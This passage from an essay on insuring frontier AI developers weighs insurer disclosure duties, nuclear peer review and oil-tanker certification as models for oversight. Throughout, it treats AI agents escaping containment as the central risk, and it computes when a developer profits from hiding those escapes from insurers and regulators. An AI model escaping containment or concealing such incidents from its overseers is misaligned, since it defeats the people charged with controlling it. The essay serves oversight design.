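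The insurer also has a reason not to put its own opinions in writing. Suppose its engineer writes a memo before the policy starts, calling the developer's containment poor. A hospital later sues over a break-in, and its lawyers obtain the memo. In the earlier example, the insurer expected to pay $2.4 million a year when the victims had a 60% chance of proving negligence. If the memo raises that chance to 80%, the expected payout rises to $3.2 million. The insurer could avoid the extra $800,000 a year by having its engineer report by phone.

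Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI insurers might also demand symbolic safeguards, meant to reduce the risk of lawsuits or penalties more than the risk of accidents. A regulator that obtained the insurer's file would then find plenty of evidence of diligence but little about whether the agents could escape.

Insurers do share some information. Trout notes that two consortiums have begun to pool data on cyber losses. Pooling works when thousands of customers contribute, because nobody can tell whose loss is whose. With only five frontier developers, if a table showed that one of them had 20 escapes, journalists could probably work out which one it was.

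### Weil's disclosure duty

Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones, because the premium contains almost no information about the most extreme catastrophes. He compares this to the existing duty of American insurers to file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, and describes disclosure as a condition of entering a large market.

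The comparison is loose, and Weil's duty would be largely new. A rate filing explains how an insurer prices a class of customers, such as drivers under 25, and contains nothing about what the insurer found in one customer's records. Trout also expects the first policies for a new risk like this to come from excess and surplus insurers, which specialise in unusual risks. American states mostly exempt those insurers from filing rates and forms.

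He doesn't specify who would receive the assessments or what would make one false. An insurer that tells a regulator the yearly chance of a claim is 1% has given a false assessment if it believes the chance is 4%, but an accident alone wouldn't prove the assessment false. The regulator could often detect the falsehood from the premium. An insurer that charged the $24 million premium in the earlier example would struggle to explain why it had reported 1%.

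Liability might also make insurers vague. If an insurer could be sued for writing "1%", it might write "between 0.1% and 10%". The law could prevent this by requiring the insurer to report the figure it used to set the price.

None of this helps much with the extreme risks that led Weil to propose the duty. An insurer has little reason to study losses far above its policy limit, so even an honest assessment might contain almost nothing about them. The insurer also couldn't pay for the consequences of a careless assessment after a catastrophe, so someone would have to check its work and penalise carelessness beforehand, as with licensed auditors.

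If insurers had to tell regulators what they learn, developers might tell their insurers less. The developer in the earlier example saves $18 million in premium by hiding its agents' escapes. Suppose that the insurer would have to report the escapes, and that the regulator would then delay the developer's next model while it investigates, costing the developer another $30 million. Hiding the escapes now saves $48 million. Since the developer's expected loss from rescission is at most $20 million a year, lying pays even if the insurer is certain to prove it. If a regulator had a 10% chance of discovering the lie each year, the fine would have to exceed $480 million to outweigh the saving, compared with $180 million without the reporting duty.

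But the duty creates this extra temptation only for facts the developer could otherwise keep from the regulator. If a law already makes developers report every escape, an honest developer bears the $30 million delay anyway, and telling the insurer costs it only the higher premium. Weil's duty would therefore discourage candour less if there were a good reporting law. However, a developer that had already broken that law would still have to lie to its insurer to avoid being caught.

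The loss of candour would mostly affect information that no reporting law can define well, such as an engineer's unease about how a model behaved in a test. Underwriters also need this information most. The American nuclear industry has tried to protect this kind of candour by keeping its reviews secret.

### Who reads a nuclear peer review

American nuclear companies set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after Three Mile Island. INPO describes its work in its own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A team visits each plant about every two years, watches the operators handle simulated emergencies, and scores the plant from 1 to 5. The company's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting, where the team often adds subjective comments, many of them intuitive, to help the company deal with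 problems before they affect its performance.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced who saw these evaluations. The table combines its findings with INPO's account from 2026.

| Reader | What it sees | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's owner | The full report and the score | Has to fix the weaknesses and keep the report confidential |
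| Other nuclear companies | Warnings based on events at other plants, but no details of another plant's evaluation | Have to act on the most serious warnings |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the nuclear companies | Copies of the evaluation reports | Looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member |
| American Nuclear Insurers, which covers claims by the public | No evaluation reports, as of 1991 | Relies on its own inspections |
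| The NRC, the federal regulator | The reports, in 1991, but only to read at the plant | Could not copy them or base regulatory action on them |
| The public | Almost nothing | |

NEIL sells nuclear companies property insurance and cover for the cost of buying electricity while a reactor is out of action. The companies own NEIL and have told INPO to send it the reports, which are their most candid reviews. But in 1991, the insurer that would have to defend them against claims from the public didn't get the reports.

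GAO gives no reason for the difference. Perhaps the companies were more comfortable confiding in an insurer that didn't have to fight victims' lawsuits. INPO also tells its members to avoid bringing its documents into litigation. Trout's mutual for AI developers would be owned by its members, like NEIL, but would cover liability, like American Nuclear Insurers, so its members might be less forthcoming than the nuclear companies are with NEIL.

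Until August 1990, the NRC mostly let its inspectors decide whether to read INPO's evaluations. Earlier that year, a House subcommittee had complained that the NRC licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports about its safety. The NRC then told the inspectors stationed at each plant to read every evaluation and record that they had done so. They also had to compare each evaluation with the NRC's own findings and make sure the plant had reported any significant safety problem. If an evaluation raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the company what it was doing about it.

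NRC staff couldn't name a case in which reading an evaluation had led to such a follow-up. They said their inspectors usually knew about the problems already, which may be true, since the inspectors worked at the plants every day. But inspectors who aren't allowed to keep a report or act on it also have little reason to search it for problems they don't know about.

The reading rule may no longer apply. INPO's chapter lists what its agreement with the NRC now covers, including some general documents, shared operating data, and the chance to watch certain evaluations if the plant's owner agrees, but it doesn't list the evaluation reports.

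INPO makes one important exception to its secrecy. When it finds something a company must report to the NRC, it first tells the company's managers so they can report it. If it learns of a violation of federal rules and the company stays silent, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out. Under a similar rule, AI insurers would keep engineers' hunches confidential but tell regulators about a break-in that the developer should have reported.

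### What nuclear secrecy costs the public

INPO's officials told GAO that wider circulation of the evaluations would make companies defensive and less open. They argued that a company worried about its reputation would try to satisfy the minimum requirements and stop aiming for excellence. In 1990 a federal court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on plant events, accepting a related argument that the agency would work less effectively if it couldn't keep its promise of confidentiality. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1992.

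INPO still defends this secrecy. Under a 2010 agreement, it gives the NRC a sworn statement explaining why the public shouldn't see the reports it shares. In a dispute that began in 2019, the NRC refused to release some old reports after INPO insisted that they were still confidential. A few early evaluations have nevertheless become public. A listing by the NRC (2020) includes 1982 and 1983 evaluations of the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants.

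Private warnings within the nuclear industry reduced what the public learned about safety problems. At the time of GAO's review, the NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year on potential safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so roughly one notice in 16 never reached the public. One of these unpublished notices would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already sent a warning.

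Private reviews also replaced some public inspections. The NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants in 1981, then cut this to between three and six a year because INPO had begun similar evaluations. NRC staff thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than their own, so safety may not have suffered. But the NRC was now relying on INPO's reports, which it couldn't keep, in place of some inspections it had controlled.

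GAO recorded INPO's argument about candour without testing it, and INPO benefits from secrecy, but the argument is plausible. An AI regulator should still be wary of copying the arrangement, because the NRC had its own inspectors at every plant and the plants had to file public reports on significant events. A regulator without inspectors at AI developers would depend much more on the insurer, and would have more need to use the findings it read.

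### How a tanker proves that it is insured

In shipping, ports in many countries accept a certificate issued by another country. The 1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage makes a tanker's owner strictly liable for a spill, with a few exceptions such as war, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee up to that limit.

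The country that registers the ship, known as the flag state, checks the insurance and issues a certificate. The ship carries the certificate on board, and other member states must accept it. They must also ensure that any such tanker entering or leaving their ports has cover, even if its flag state is outside the convention.

Victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can use the defences the owner would have had, except the owner's bankruptcy, and it can refuse to pay if the owner's own wilful misconduct caused the damage. It can't use any other defence it would have had against a claim by the owner, so it generally can't refuse to pay victims because the insurance application was false. This protects victims more firmly than some American states protect people injured by drivers.

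The certificate identifies the ship, the owner, the insurer, and the type and duration of the cover, but it doesn't describe the condition of the hull. Ports and insurers learn about that mainly from classification societies, private bodies that write technical standards for ships and inspect them.

Ship classification began in London in the eighteenth century, when marine underwriters wanted to know which ships were sound. Like UL, the testing laboratory that fire insurers founded, classification societies later came to depend on the businesses they inspect. Shipowners now choose and pay them. Insurers usually require a ship to stay in class, which means that a society certifies the ship as meeting the society's standards. Many of the countries where ships are registered also let the societies carry out official safety inspections for them. A surveyor who finds corrosion may be working for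 both the owner and a government on the same visit, while an insurer relies on the result.

### The Erika

In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker almost 25 years old, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified that the ship met its own standards and had also issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf. The *Erika* had moved to RINA from the French society Bureau Veritas the year before.

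In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager of causing pollution. The court found that RINA had been careless when it renewed the ship's certificate. RINA had argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted on Malta's behalf, but it was still convicted, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

A classification society in RINA's position could lose the owner's business by demanding expensive repairs. If it approved a weak ship, most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in choosing the surveyor. Working for a flag state might have made RINA more independent, but it also gave RINA an argument for escaping responsibility. An insurer that assessed AI developers for a government could make the same argument, so the law should rule it out in advance.

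The ship's liability insurer had little at stake. The convention limited the owner's liability, and so the compulsory insurance, to about €13 million. An international fund financed by oil companies brought the total compensation available to about €185 million, and the French courts put the damage at about €200 million. The insurer's share was less than 7% of that, so it would have had little reason to spend millions checking the surveyor's work.

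The result was different after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002 and spilled its oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the society that had certified the ship, in New York, but lost in 2012 because an appeals court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless. Weil's duty would need to specify which of these standards applied to insurers. An insurer that overlooked obvious escapes in a developer's logs might have to pay under the French standard, but under the American one it could probably avoid liability by arguing that it had been incompetent rather than reckless.

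When a shipowner changes classification societies, European law now requires the old society to give the new one the ship's full inspection history. An AI insurance mandate could require the same when a developer changes insurers, so that the developer couldn't hide a bad assessment from the new insurer.

### A certificate for an international AI agency

No published proposal appears to give liability insurers a role in checking what developers tell an international AI agency. Weil and Trout both propose national laws. Trout comes fairly close when he suggests that a specialised insurer could fit into a government's emergency plans and might work with the government to identify new threats. An international version might work like the oil convention, though the details here are inference.

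Suppose an agency relies on developers in several countries to report their training runs and incidents, and has no inspectors of its own in their offices. Each member state certifies that its developers have $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes. The other members accept the certificate and bar products from any developer without one.

The agency would know from a genuine certificate that a named insurer had promised to pay up to a certain sum during a certain period, and that a government had vouched for this. It would also know whom to ask for more information. Under the oil convention, cover can't end early until three months after the flag state's authorities receive notice. If AI insurers had to give the agency similar notice, it would learn of an insurer's withdrawal even if the developer said nothing. The agency would have to ask the reason, since the insurer might simply be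 short of money.

The certificate wouldn't show that the developer's models were safe, because an insurer can cover a dangerous developer at a high enough price. It also wouldn't show that the developer had told the truth. If the law makes insurers pay victims even when the application was false, as the oil convention does, a certificate obtained by lying is still valid.

The agency would therefore also want the premium and the insurer's assessment, and it would need to know where the insurer got its evidence. If a developer reports two escapes to the agency and sends the same summary to its insurer, the insurer's report will also mention two escapes, but this doesn't corroborate the developer's report. Agreement between the reports would be evidence if the insurer had picked 20,000 runs at random and read the original logs. The certificate could state which method the insurer used.

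A government might also accept an insurer that couldn't pay. For example, a country that wants to attract a developer might let a local company with $50 million in capital and no reinsurance sell it the $2 billion policy. The company's certificate would look like any other. If weak containment adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a full claim, a well-funded insurer that overlooks it loses an average of $20 million a year. The local company can lose only its $50 million, so overlooking the problem costs it an average of $500,000 a year, and it won't pay for a $3 million investigation.

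A captive would be worse, since the developer would own the insurer meant to question it. Trout adds that captives file less with regulators and have fewer duties to share information. Financial ratings also matter less to them because they don't sell to other customers. A state that accepted a captive would know less about its developer and have less to pass on to the agency.

The oil convention doesn't deal with this problem well. The flag state sets the conditions for issuing a certificate, and another country that doubts the insurer's finances can request consultations but must otherwise accept the certificate. Since 2022, European governments have worried that many tankers carrying Russian oil have insurers that couldn't pay for a major spill. An AI agency would need the power to reject an insurer. It could also require a high financial rating and ban pure captives, as Trout suggests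 for a national mandate, and ask for proof that outside reinsurers had taken some of the risk.

Even a strong insurer might be unable to send its assessment abroad, because its government could treat details of a frontier model as a security secret. One possible compromise, based on the NRC's old reading rule, is to let the agency's staff read the assessment at the insurer's office without taking a copy. Unlike the NRC's inspectors in 1991, they would need the right to act on what they read. If the insurer had counted 20 escapes and the developer had reported two, the agency could then demand the original logs.
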